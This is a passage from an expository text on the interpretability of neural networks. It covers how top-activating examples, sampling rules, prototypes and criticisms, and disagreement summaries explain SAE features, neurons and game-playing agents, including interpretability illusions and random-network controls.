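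αᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · (h − b) + cᵢ)

where wᵢ is a learned vector for the feature, b is the constant vector that the decoder adds, and cᵢ is a learned number. The dot product measures how far h − b points in the direction wᵢ. If the result after adding cᵢ is negative, the activation is zero.

If the dot product is 7.5, 3.0, 1.2 and −4.0 for four tokens and cᵢ is −2, the activations are 5.5, 1.0, 0 and 0. Here cᵢ acts as a threshold that keeps the activation at zero for weak matches. Since b and cᵢ shift the result by the same amount for every token, they affect how often the feature fires but not the order of the tokens on which it fires, which depends only on wᵢ.

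The decoder direction uᵢ, which determines what the feature adds to the reconstruction, is not used to choose the examples. Training adjusts wᵢ and uᵢ together, so they are related, but a list of top examples is direct evidence only about when a feature fires. This is one reason Meng and colleagues feed uᵢ into a language model and train the model to describe it without any examples in its input.

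To learn when αᵢ is high, the researcher collects inputs on which it is high, so αᵢ is both the quantity being explained and the score that selects the evidence. An advantage is that nobody has to decide in advance what the feature might be about or which inputs are important. Someone who began with a list of concepts to look for would probably not think of a feature for "gu" at the start of a word.

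The disadvantage is that every unit has a highest-scoring set of inputs, even a direction chosen at random. The existence of a list therefore doesn't show that the unit responds to anything a person could name, and the reader has to judge whether the inputs belong together. Meng and colleagues read the lists for 200 randomly chosen features from one layer of Gemma 3 27B, a Google language model, and found no sufficiently coherent pattern for 155 of them. This figure comes from one SAE and one set of readers, but it is much higher than one would expect from the striking features that papers tend to print.

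HIGHLIGHTS, by contrast, selects a state because the gap between its Q-values is large, while the viewer wants to know which action the agent takes. Suppose one Pac-Man agent has Q-values of 900 for going right and 150 for going left, and another agent has the same numbers reversed. The junction has an importance of 750 for both, yet they go in opposite directions. Because the score doesn't determine which action the agent takes, the clip can still surprise the viewer, whereas the activations on a list of top examples cannot. But a feature's activation can't be wrong in the way a badly trained agent's Q-values can, because it is not an estimate of anything else.

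### Photographs and synthetic images

Researchers first used top examples to explain image networks. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014), Zeiler and Fergus displayed the image patches that most strongly activated a network's units. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues applied the method to SAE features and had a language model summarize each feature's top examples. Templeton and colleagues extended the method in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) to features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model much larger than the one Bricken and colleagues studied.

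Between these, many researchers preferred to generate images instead of selecting them. Erhan and colleagues had introduced activation maximization, the technique that Rupprecht and colleagues later adapted to game-playing agents, in 2009. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert developed a widely used version in *Feature Visualization* (2017). It starts with an image x, typically random noise, and changes the pixels step by step to increase

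a(x) − R(x)

where a(x) is the unit's activation and R(x) is a penalty that discourages unnatural images. At each step, the algorithm computes how a small change in every pixel would affect this quantity and moves all the pixels in the direction that raises it.

Supporters of synthetic images argue that photographs contain misleading correlations. Dogs' eyes almost always appear with dogs' faces, so a set of photographs may not reveal whether a unit responds to the eye or to the whole face. An image built from scratch should contain only what drives the unit. Critics reply that the result depends heavily on the penalty R(x). Images made without it look like noise, but adding it makes it unclear how much of the pattern comes from the network and how much from the designer.

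*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this question with human participants. The units to explain were *feature maps* in Inception V1, an image-recognition network. A feature map responds to one learned pattern at every position in the image, and the method of Olah and colleagues maximizes its average response over all positions.

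In each trial, a participant saw two photographs, one from the top of the activation ranking and one from the bottom, and had to choose the one that activated the feature map strongly. The participant then learned the correct answer. In some trials, the two photographs appeared between nine example images that activated the feature map very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. These examples were either other photographs or synthetic images. The remaining trials had no examples.

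Ten people who knew about such networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 feature maps. They chose correctly 92 percent of the time with photographs and 82 percent with synthetic images. Without examples, they did little better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. They were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a simple baseline and were surprised that they helped more than the synthetic images.

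A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 feature maps, varied the number and kind of examples. With a single strongly activating image, participants were right 73 percent of the time if it was a photograph and 64 percent if it was synthetic. With nine strong and nine weak examples, they reached 91 percent with photographs and 72 percent with synthetic images. The photograph result was almost the same as in the first experiment, but the synthetic result was ten points lower.

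The 13 laypeople did about as well as the ten experts, with no significant difference between the groups. In the first experiment, feature maps hand-picked for being easy to interpret did not produce significantly better results than random ones. This is some evidence that the advantage of photographs does not depend on a few easily interpreted feature maps.

### Recognizing an image and knowing what matters in it

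These results show that examples help people recognize what a unit responds to, but the task was as easy as the designers could make it because the two photographs came from opposite ends of the ranking. Borowski and colleagues warn that accuracy may be lower for less extreme images. Photographs may also have had an advantage as examples because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues answer that natural images are the appropriate test because people mostly want to know how a network handles them.

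That answer is reasonable, but it doesn't explain how participants found the right image. Someone could match a new photograph to the examples by its general appearance without knowing what the unit detects. Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised that participants chose correctly and could not tell why.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) removed that shortcut in a follow-up study, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a gray or colored square covering a different part. One square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Because both copies came from the same photograph, participants couldn't rely on overall resemblance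 and had to know which part of the picture mattered to the unit.

Zimmermann and colleagues recruited 50 crowdworkers for each of five conditions:

| Examples shown | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Nine synthetic images | 67% |
| Nine photographs | 66–67% |
| Five photographs and four synthetic images | 66–67% |
| Nine photographs, blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

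Synthetic images had no significant advantage over the other kinds here, although they should have done best if they isolate the cause of a unit's response. Photographs also lost their lead. Blurred photographs, the visual equivalent of marking the most active tokens in a sentence, showed participants exactly which patch mattered in each example, but participants did no better on a new picture.

People who saw no examples were still right 60 percent of the time, so examples added only six or seven points. Without examples, people may have assumed that a unit responds to the main object and chosen the copy that left it visible. The comparison with the earlier study is not exact, since participants in this one saw no weakly activating images. But the gap between the two results is large enough to suggest that much of the success in the first task came from recognizing similar pictures.

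Both studies used Inception V1, which is small and old by current standards. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared nine vision models in experiments with people and found that neither larger models nor larger training datasets made units easier to interpret. The newest models appeared less interpretable than older ones. High accuracy on Inception V1 may therefore overstate how much examples would help with a newer network.

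### Tests since 2025

Recent studies often replace the human participants with a language model, which can judge thousands of features. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) applied the two-image task to SAE features, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra as the judge. They sampled 1,000 features and made five pairs of test images for each. The two images in a pair had similar overall representations in the vision model but strongly different activations of the feature, which makes the task harder than choosing between images from the two ends of an activation ranking.

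They tested two vision models on two collections of bird photographs (NABirds and CUB), one of cars, and ImageNet, a large general collection. These are the accuracies for one of the models, DINOv3:

| What the judge saw | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A written description based on the top images | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| The top images | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
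| The top images and images with low activation | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |

The top images beat the written descriptions on every collection, for both models, even though GPT-5.6-Terra itself had written the descriptions from those images. Turning the examples into a sentence therefore loses useful information. The difference is less than one point on ImageNet, perhaps because an ordinary description is enough to separate broad categories. It is much larger for birds and cars, where the relevant detail may be hard to put into words.

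Adding images with low activation raised GPT-5.6-Terra's accuracy in every case, by about two points on ImageNet and four to seven points on the other collections. Borowski and colleagues had found the same tendency in people, three of whom said that the weakly activating images were important for their decisions. A standard list of top examples leaves these images out. Both studies suggest that a few of them would be worth including, although GPT-5.6-Terra's accuracy does not directly measure how well a person would do.

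Some ambiguity can remain even with low-activation images. For one bird feature, the top images showed pale tail feathers, but the feature could also have been responding to the tail's position, its prominence, or the bird being in flight. When Gu and colleagues raised the feature's activation inside the model and converted the result back into a picture, the tail turned a brighter white. Adding such pictures to the other evidence raised accuracy by between one and two points on birds and cars. On ImageNet, accuracy rose slightly for one vision model and fell slightly for the other.

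## Choosing between extreme, typical and varied examples

Most pipelines still explain a feature using only its highest activations. Van der Ben and colleagues kept ten per feature because that number was standard and fit their budget. How well the top-ranked examples represent the rest depends on how the scores are distributed, and simple arithmetic shows how unrepresentative they can be.

### What a top-k rule leaves out

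Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 text snippets of kind A, with a mean activation of 10, and 20,000 of kind B, with a mean of 4. Within each kind, the activations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A researcher lists the 20 snippets with the highest activations.

All 20 snippets are A, because the twentieth-highest A snippet has an activation of about 12 and the highest B snippet reaches only about 8. Yet A accounts for just 1,000 of the 21,000 firings, or 4.8 percent. Weighting each firing by its strength raises A's share only to 11 percent, since A contributes 10,000 of a total activation of 90,000. A reader of the list would describe the A firings correctly but have no hint that B exists, since the first B snippet wouldn't appear until the list was nearly a thousand snippets long.

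The researcher could instead rank all the snippets with nonzero activations, divide them into four equal groups (quartiles) of 5,250, and draw five at random from each. All of the A snippets are in the top quartile and make up 19 percent of it, so the five drawn from it include about one A on average. The full sample of 20 then has about one A and nineteen B.

That is close to the true proportions, but the sample has a 35 percent chance of containing no A. Twenty snippets drawn at random from all the firings would also include about one A on average, and would contain no A 38 percent of the time. The results are similar because the quartiles are equal in size, so drawing equally from each is much like drawing at random.

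An alternative is to divide the range of activations into four bands of equal width and show five snippets from each. If the highest activation is 13.2, each band is 3.3 wide, and the sample contains about nine A and eleven B snippets. The reader is almost certain to see both kinds but could easily think they are equally common. Adding the ten top-activating snippets to the quartile sample instead gives about eleven A and nineteen B.

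The same problem arises with agents. Suppose an agent has a fault that occurs in 2 percent of states, all of them low in importance, perhaps because each mistake costs little or because the agent underestimates the cost. The five most important states show none of it. Five states drawn at random include at least one faulty state with probability

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096

or about 10 percent. For a 95 percent chance, the number of states n has to satisfy 1 − 0.98ⁿ ≥ 0.95, which requires 149 independently drawn states. For rare faults, the number needed is roughly 3 divided by the fault's frequency, so a fault in one state out of a thousand would take about 3,000.

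These figures count only the state for which each clip was selected, but a clip also shows neighboring states. Five 40-state clips show 200 states in all. If the faulty states were scattered independently, the chance of seeing at least one would be 98 percent. But neighboring states tend to be alike, and if the faulty states come in long stretches, the chance would be not much more than 10 percent. A clip of an important state could also include a faulty state just before or after it.

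### Sampling across activation levels

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) measured how the sampling rule affects descriptions of real features. They ran ten million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, and recorded the activations of its SAE features. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then wrote a description of each feature from 40 snippets of 32 tokens each. The snippets were either the feature's top examples, a random sample of its firings, or equal numbers from different quantiles (equal-sized groups, like the quartiles above).

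They scored the descriptions in three ways. In *detection*, a language model uses the description to judge whether the feature fires on a given text. In *fuzzing*, it sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are on the right tokens. The *embedding* test turns the description and the texts into vectors and checks whether texts on which the feature fires are closer to the description than other texts are. These are the median scores, where 0.5 is what guessing would achieve:

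| Snippets used to write the description | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of firings | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each quantile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Top examples | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| None (a random description) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Random and quantile sampling scored about the same, as expected from the arithmetic above. Both beat top examples in fuzzing and detection, but top examples did best in the embedding test.

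The differences between rules are modest. In detection, the middle half of features scored between about 0.62 and 0.85 under every rule, so scores varied far more between features than between rules. Increasing the number of snippets from 10 to 40 raised the fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76, about as much as changing the rule did, and using 60 brought no further gain. However, these scores are medians, which would hardly change if a minority of features behaved like the one with kinds A and B.

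The results also depend on which texts the test uses. Paulo and colleagues scored each description on 100 texts on which the feature fired, ten from each tenth of its activation range by rank, and 100 on which it did not. For the feature in the calculation, a description that fits only A would cover about five of the 100 activating texts. Even if it ruled out every non-activating text, its accuracy would be about 52 percent. If the activating texts all came from the top of the ranking, the same description would score 100 percent. Paulo and colleagues criticize earlier evaluations in which descriptions were written from top examples and then tested on a small part of the activation range.

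Descriptions based on top examples were better at ruling out texts on which the feature doesn't fire, but they missed more of the weak activations. All the descriptions became less accurate as activations got weaker, and those based on top examples lost accuracy fastest.

For some features, it may hardly matter how the examples are chosen. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) sorted features into five groups by how accurately a reader could recognize their activating texts. In the most accurate group, accuracy stayed high from the strongest activations to the weakest, while in the others it fell more sharply. If a feature responds to the same thing at every activation strength, its top examples represent the rest well.

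Two features in the study by Paulo and colleagues show how each rule for choosing examples can fail. The top examples of one feature led to a description about buffers, things that separate or protect. A sample from the whole range showed that the feature also fires on "buff", "buffs" and the name "Buffy". The broader description scored 0.93 in detection and the narrower one 0.74. The other feature responds to food, especially leftovers, and the description based on its top examples scored 0.89. Given a random sample, the language model missed the pattern and wrote a vague description about prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which scored 0.54.

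Weak activations can reveal part of what a feature does or hide a pattern that is clear in the strongest ones. Readers can't tell from a single sample which has happened, so it makes sense to write one description from each kind of sample and test both across the whole range of activations.

A similar choice arises when researchers decide which features to examine. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked features by how much worse a language model predicted text when they set each feature to zero. They then retrained the SAE from different random starting values. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 highest-ranked features had no close match in the new SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

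The cause was a few extremely large activation values, which the SAE can reconstruct with many different combinations of features. In two Gemma models, where these values dominate less, 87 and 92 percent of the top 50 features had a match. So in at least some models, the features at the top of such a ranking are not representative of the SAE's features.

### Typical cases and the cases they miss

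Sampling by activation level doesn't require judging which inputs are alike. A rule that compares inputs with each other can avoid filling the limited set of examples with near-copies, as HIGHLIGHTS-DIV does for clips of an agent. But a diversity rule that only removes near-copies from the top of a ranking doesn't add examples from further down. If the thousand A snippets were all worded differently, such a rule could select twenty varied snippets that were all still A.

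*Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) replaces the ranking with a method called MMD-critic. It chooses typical cases, called prototypes, and then *criticisms*, which are cases the prototypes represent poorly. Kim and colleagues explain in slides about the work that they added criticisms because people tend to over-generalize from examples.

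The method needs a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two items are. For a dataset of n items, it looks for a set S of m prototypes that makes the following quantity large:

J(S) = (2 / nm) Σ k(x, z) − (1 / m²) Σ k(z, z′)

The first sum runs over every item x in the dataset and every prototype z, so it rewards prototypes that resemble many items. The second sum runs over all pairs of prototypes and penalizes prototypes that resemble each other. The algorithm adds one prototype at a time, always the one that increases J the most.

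To find criticisms, the method computes for each item x its average similarity to the dataset minus its average similarity to the prototypes:

f(x) = (1/n) Σ k(x, y) − (1/m) Σ k(x, z)

Here y runs over the dataset and z over the prototypes. A large positive value means the dataset has many items like x and the prototypes have too few, while a large negative value means the prototypes have too many. The criticisms are the items with the largest absolute values, and a further term keeps them different from each other.

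For example, suppose three kinds of item make up 60, 30 and 10 percent of a dataset, and that similarity is 1 within a kind and 0 between kinds. With a budget of three prototypes, the method picks two of the most common kind and one of the next. The values of f are then 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 for the most common kind, 0.30 − 0.33 = −0.03 for the next, and 0.10 − 0 = 0.10 for the rarest, so the first criticism comes from the rarest kind.

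If a similarity measure separated the A and B snippets this cleanly, 20 prototypes chosen from the feature's firings would be one A and nineteen B. Quartile sampling gives the same mix on average, but has a 35 percent chance of missing A. Such a measure is hard to find. For instance, one that groups texts by topic might put A and B together if they differ only in grammar.

In a test on photographs of dog breeds, the criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion, and dogs in costumes. In a pilot study, people saw examples from six related groups, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and assigned a new photograph to one of the groups. They were right 87.5 percent of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75 percent with prototypes alone, 55 percent with random examples, and 56 percent with all the images. Adding criticisms raised the average time per question from 1.04 to 1.37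 minutes.

The study had only four participants, as Jitkrittum (2017) points out in journal-club slides also titled *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* The difference between prototypes alone and prototypes with criticisms is small compared with the variation in scores, so the evidence for criticisms is weak. The result for the full set of images suggests, though, that showing people more examples need not help.

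### Contrasts between two agents

All the rules so far are for explaining one agent or feature. Someone choosing between two agents mostly needs to see where they differ, and separate summaries may not show this. Two good agents are likely to rate the same moments as important and act the same way in them, so their HIGHLIGHTS summaries can look alike even if the agents behave differently elsewhere.

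Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, present an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS that compares the agents directly:

1. One agent, the leader, plays the game. In every state, the algorithm also looks up the action the other agent would take.
2. When the two actions differ, the other agent plays on from that state for a few steps, while the algorithm records what happens.
3. The algorithm returns the game to the state where they disagreed, and the leader continues.
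4. After ten games, the agents swap roles, because the leader determines which states come up.
5. The algorithm ranks the disagreements by importance and keeps the top five, leaving out clips that overlap too much.

To measure importance, the algorithm looks at where each agent ends up. It first rescales each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1, since two agents may use different scales. The value V of a state is the highest rescaled Q-value of one agent plus that of the other, and the importance of a disagreement is

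|V(where the leader ends up) − V(where the other agent ends up)|

Suppose the two agents rate the leader's final state at 0.8 and 0.7, and the other agent's final state at 0.4 and 0.3. The ratings sum to 1.5 and 0.7, so the importance is 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.8. If one car overtakes on the left and the other on the right and they end up in the same state, the importance is zero, even if each agent had rated the other's choice as bad.

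Amitai and Amir tested disagreement summaries on Frogger, a game where a frog must cross a road and a river. They trained three agents that all played reasonably well, with average scores of 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. Each of 74 participants saw either disagreement summaries or a separate HIGHLIGHTS summary of each agent, and picked the better agent in each pair. Participants who saw disagreement summaries were right significantly more often for all three pairs, including the two agents with nearly equal scores (p = 0.018).

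Part of the advantage may come from the format. Disagreement summaries showed both agents on the same screen in the same situation, while the HIGHLIGHTS summaries were separate videos. The study doesn't separate the effect of choosing different states from the effect of showing the agents together.

The results of a second study were less clear. Amitai and Amir trained cars to drive on a highway with different priorities, such as speed or distance from other cars, and asked 45 people which car showed a given trait more strongly. One comparison was between a car that favored speed and the right-hand lane and a car that kept its distance. Disagreement summaries did significantly better in this comparison, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS summary of the distance-keeping car happened to show it only in the right-hand lane. In the other comparison, disagreement summaries did worse on one question,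 though not significantly. Participants had no clear preference between the two kinds of summary and were about equally confident with both.

This makes sense, because a car's general style shows in everything it does, while a disagreement summary covers only the states in which the two cars choose differently. It also leaves out any mistake the agents share, such as one that both agents in the earlier calculation might make in the same 2 percent of states.

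The method also needs Q-values from both agents and a simulator that can return to an earlier state, so it suits developers comparing versions of their own system better than customers choosing between products.

### Contrasts for features

For a feature, the natural contrast is between inputs that activate it strongly and inputs that activate it weakly or not at all. Gu and colleagues' two-image task lets us compare this contrast with *interventions*, the pictures they made by changing a feature's activation inside the vision model. The table lists the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the language model judge is given other evidence in addition to the top images. Each cell gives the result for the vision model DINOv3 first, then for SigLIP 2.

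| Added to the top images | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images with low activation | +6.7 / +6.9 | +6.0 / +6.6 | +5.8 / +3.9 | +2.2 / +1.7 |
| Interventions | +1.9 / +2.8 | +1.1 / +1.7 | +1.0 / +0.5 | −3.3 / +0.5 |
| Both | +8.5 / +8.2 | +7.1 / +8.0 | +6.9 / +5.5 | +1.5 / +2.1 |

Images with low activation helped more than interventions in all eight cases, and they take much less work because the researcher already has them. Interventions need a second network to turn the altered activations back into a picture, and Gu and colleagues found that the feature moved in the intended direction only 64.4 percent of the time.

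Interventions can still help when properties occur together in photographs, as with the white tail feathers. The benchmark did not test images from the middle of the activation range, so it does not show whether varied examples would have helped as much as low ones.

Useful contrasting examples are harder to find for text, because an SAE feature has an activation of exactly zero on nearly all of it, so the lowest-activating snippets are a random collection. Paulo and colleagues note that most features are active in less than 0.1 percent of their dataset. Suppose a feature fires on the word "return" only in discussions of investments. Random snippets are unlikely to contain "return" at all, so they can't rule out the simpler description that the feature fires on "return" in any context.

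A near miss, such as a sentence about returning a library book, would rule it out. Paulo and colleagues suggest finding such cases among texts that activate other features whose decoder directions are close to the feature's own. They cite earlier work in which many descriptions failed to distinguish a feature from others close to it. Near misses would help both in writing a description and in testing it.

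### Matching the rule to the purpose

| Purpose | What to show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Get a first idea of what a feature responds to | Top examples beside low-activation inputs or near misses | Weaker activations may have a different cause |
| Describe everything a feature fires on | Examples from all activation levels, with a few from the top | Weak examples can obscure a clear pattern |
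| Estimate how common a behavior or kind of input is | A random sample | Rare cases need a very large sample |
| Check how an agent handles moments when much is at stake | The most important states, with a diversity rule | Faults in low-importance states don't appear |
| Learn the usual cases in a collection and the exceptions | Prototypes and criticisms | The result depends on the similarity measure |
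| Choose between two agents | States where they disagree | Shared faults don't appear |
| Find a rare fault | A targeted search, such as REACT's search over starting positions | The result gives no idea of how often the fault occurs |

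## How top-activating examples mislead about features

BERT's neuron 221 seemed to detect questions about what songs mean when Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at its top-activating sentences from the Quora collection. Its top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940 or Everton discussing a new stadium in June 2006. Its top sentences from online novels described characters taking things out of bags and clothes, such as a document from a briefcase or a walkie-talkie from a coat.

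Each list has an obvious theme, and a reader who saw only one would describe the neuron with confidence. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an *interpretability illusion*, a clear pattern in the examples that doesn't hold for the neuron in general. When a feature responds to two kinds of snippet, showing weaker activations exposes the second kind, but that might not help here because few Quora questions read like a passage about the Battle of Britain, at any level of activation.

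### Random directions look meaningful too

Bolukbasi and colleagues used four corpora, with 624,712 sentences in all, to find out how common the illusion is. The corpora were the Quora questions, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 sentences from Wikipedia at large, and 198,085 from novels. The researchers drew up sets of ten sentences, which were either the top ten for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction in the space of activations, or ten picked at random.

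Two annotators judged each set. They knew which corpus the sentences came from but not how the set had been chosen. A pattern was any property that at least three of the ten sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length.

| What the annotators saw | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron (25) | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction (33) | 82% | 0% | 18% |
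| Random sentences (29) | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns were mostly real, in that top-activating sentences resembled each other far more than random ones did. But random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did. If a list is equally likely to come from a neuron or a random direction, and both annotators find a pattern in it, the chance that it came from a neuron is 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.82), or 49 percent. A coherent list is therefore not evidence that a neuron is a special unit.

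The patterns also changed with the corpus. After Bolukbasi and colleagues merged patterns that meant the same thing, neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

A random direction may also carry meaning, since it mixes many quantities that the network represents, but a single description of such a mixture will be wrong. The samples are also small. In the novels, for example, both annotators found a pattern for only three of six neurons.

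### Why the lists are coherent but disagree

The ten easternmost towns in Norway are Arctic towns near the Russian border, while the ten easternmost in Portugal are inland towns near the Spanish border. Both lists are coherent because towns at the edge of a country are often close together, but neither shows what "east" means. Bolukbasi and colleagues give a similar account of top-activating examples in BERT.

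The four corpora occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its activations with high accuracy. So the sentences farthest along a given direction come from a different region for each corpus.

Pooling the corpora would not necessarily have helped. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared each neuron's top ten activations between pairs of corpora. In 62 percent of cases, every top-ten sentence from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than every top-ten sentence from the other, so a top-ten list drawn from both corpora would contain sentences from only one.

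Within a region, BERT places similar sentences near each other, so the sentences at the edge in any given direction are often alike. To test this, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how similar the top ten sentences were to each other and how similar each was to its ten nearest neighbors, then scored the overlap between the two distributions from 0 to 1. The overlap averaged 0.026 for lists with a pattern and 0.010 for lists without one (p = 0.0004). This supports the explanation, but both values are low, and the difference was statistically significant in only two of the four corpora when tested separately. The test can't show how much of the illusion comes from neighboring sentences.

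A few unusual sentences also appear in many of the top-ten lists. One Quora question, about the slang word "lolos" in a Dr. Dre song, was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. The 1 percent of questions farthest from the rest filled 48 percent of all top-ten places. These outliers do not fully explain the illusion, which persisted after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 10 percent of questions.

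The remaining cause is the annotators, who disagreed about 38 percent of the random sets. Some saw patterns much more readily than others, with one reporting 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

### Directions that keep their meaning

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT could represent a concept such as mathematics:

- A *global* concept has a direction that works everywhere. Starting from any sentence and moving that way, one finds more and more sentences about mathematics.
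- A *dataset-level* concept has a direction that works only in the region where one corpus lies.
- A *local* concept has no direction. Sentences about mathematics sit together in a cluster, but no direction leads steadily toward more of them.

A list of top examples can look the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each corpus by a neuron's activation, split it into five equal groups, and counted how often a given token occurred in each group. They looked for counts that kept rising or kept falling from the first group to the last. Counts in random order would do this 1.7 percent of the time, since only two of the 120 possible orders qualify.

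The test covered 915 tokens that were common in all four corpora. Within a single corpus, between 23 and 30 percent of neuron-token pairs showed a steady trend. Most of these trends did not carry over to the other corpora. Only 0.8 percent of pairs rose steadily in all four, and another 0.8 percent fell steadily.

That is still far more than chance would produce. If trends in different corpora were independent, the single-corpus rates imply that only about 0.06 percent of pairs would agree in all four. So BERT does have some global directions, but they mostly involve very common tokens, such as quotation marks, "can" and "is", and none is as specific as the meaning of songs.

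The test works because it uses the full range of activations and more than one corpus. Even for a neuron with a global direction, the top ten sentences may share some other property, or each may reflect a different concept that the neuron responds to.

### A more varied corpus

One remedy is to draw the examples from a wider collection of text. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, did this for GPT-2 and Pythia models, taking the top 20 of 10,000 passages from the Pile, which combines many smaller datasets, including code, books and academic writing. They checked 50 sets of top passages, and each set included passages from at least two of these datasets, most commonly four.

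Neo and colleagues also chose neurons whose role they could infer without looking at examples. Each neuron's output weights point toward one token, such as "as" or "only", so the neuron makes the model more likely to predict that token next. A description of the neuron can therefore be checked against that token as well as against the top-activating examples.

Both precautions make the illusion less likely, but Neo and colleagues accept that it could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum in only one kind of text. They did not study weaker activations. Even two broad corpora can give different results, as the Pile and C4 did in tests by van der Ben and colleagues.

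### Features from networks that have learned nothing

SAE features may have these problems too, even though each one is zero on nearly all text. A BERT neuron, by contrast, has some activation on every sentence, so every corpus contains sentences at the far end of its direction. The SAE counterpart to the comparison with random directions is to train an SAE on a network with random weights and check whether its features look meaningful.

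Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Other versions kept the trained vectors for the input tokens, or used weights that Pythia's developers had saved before training began. As a control, they fed a trained model new random noise in place of each token, so the same word had a different input each time it appeared.

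They then trained SAEs on each version and sampled 100 features per SAE. Llama 3.1 70B described the features and took the fuzzing test, in which it judged whether the right tokens in a text were marked. For the largest model, scores for the trained and randomized networks overlapped, while scores for the noise control stayed near chance. A high average score therefore doesn't show that the features reflect anything the network learned.

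The descriptions of these features can be accurate, so the problem differs from that of neuron 221. A random network still carries information about its input. The token "gu" always enters as the same vector, and multiplying by random weights usually leaves it distinguishable from other tokens. An SAE can then learn a feature that fires on "gu", and a reader can correctly describe it that way but would be mistaken to conclude that training had given the network a use for "gu".

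Heap and colleagues found a measure that does separate trained networks from randomized ones. For each feature, they took the share of its total activation that fell on each distinct token and computed the entropy of those shares, which is low if a few tokens account for nearly all of the activation. Entropy increased from layer to layer in trained networks, as one would expect if later layers represent more general things, but stayed low in randomized networks. Entropy is only a rough measure of how abstract a feature is, and Heap and colleagues call the analysis preliminary.

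Other comparisons are more favorable to SAEs. Heap and colleagues found a clearer gap between trained and random networks in smaller Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that description scores distinguished trained one-layer networks from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) directly compared features from trained and random versions of Pythia-70M and found only a small similarity.

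So SAEs recover something from training. But a list of top-activating examples in which a feature fires on only one token, or a few variants of it, is weak evidence that the feature reflects training, because many features from a random network would have similar lists.

### Features that a second SAE does not find

If a feature is a real part of the network, a second SAE trained on the same network should find it too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. They found that the SAEs shared only 30 percent of their features, and concluded that an SAE is a useful way to break up a network's activations, not a complete list of the features the network uses.

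According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), descriptions of features that fail to recur more often mention fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, while descriptions of stable features more often mention phrases, grammatical roles or broader groups of meanings. Stable features also did better in the detection test, with 4.5 times as many perfect scores. A description based on surface details is therefore some reason to check whether the feature recurs.

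A good description does not replace that check. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. In one Gemma model, 2 percent of the features learned from 5 million tokens had a close match in the 500-million-token SAE, compared with 29 percent of those learned from 50 million. Description scores showed no such trend, and in several settings SAEs trained on less data scored higher. Someone choosing among these SAEs only by their descriptions could therefore pick one whose features hardly ever reappear in the SAE trained on the most data.

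Some of the instability can be fixed. In GPT-2, the unstable top features result from extremely large activation values, which put most of the variation in the network's activations along a single direction. Delisle and Tan removed that direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. Across all of an SAE's features, however, the share stayed between 44 and 68 percent.

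### Features with gaps in what they detect

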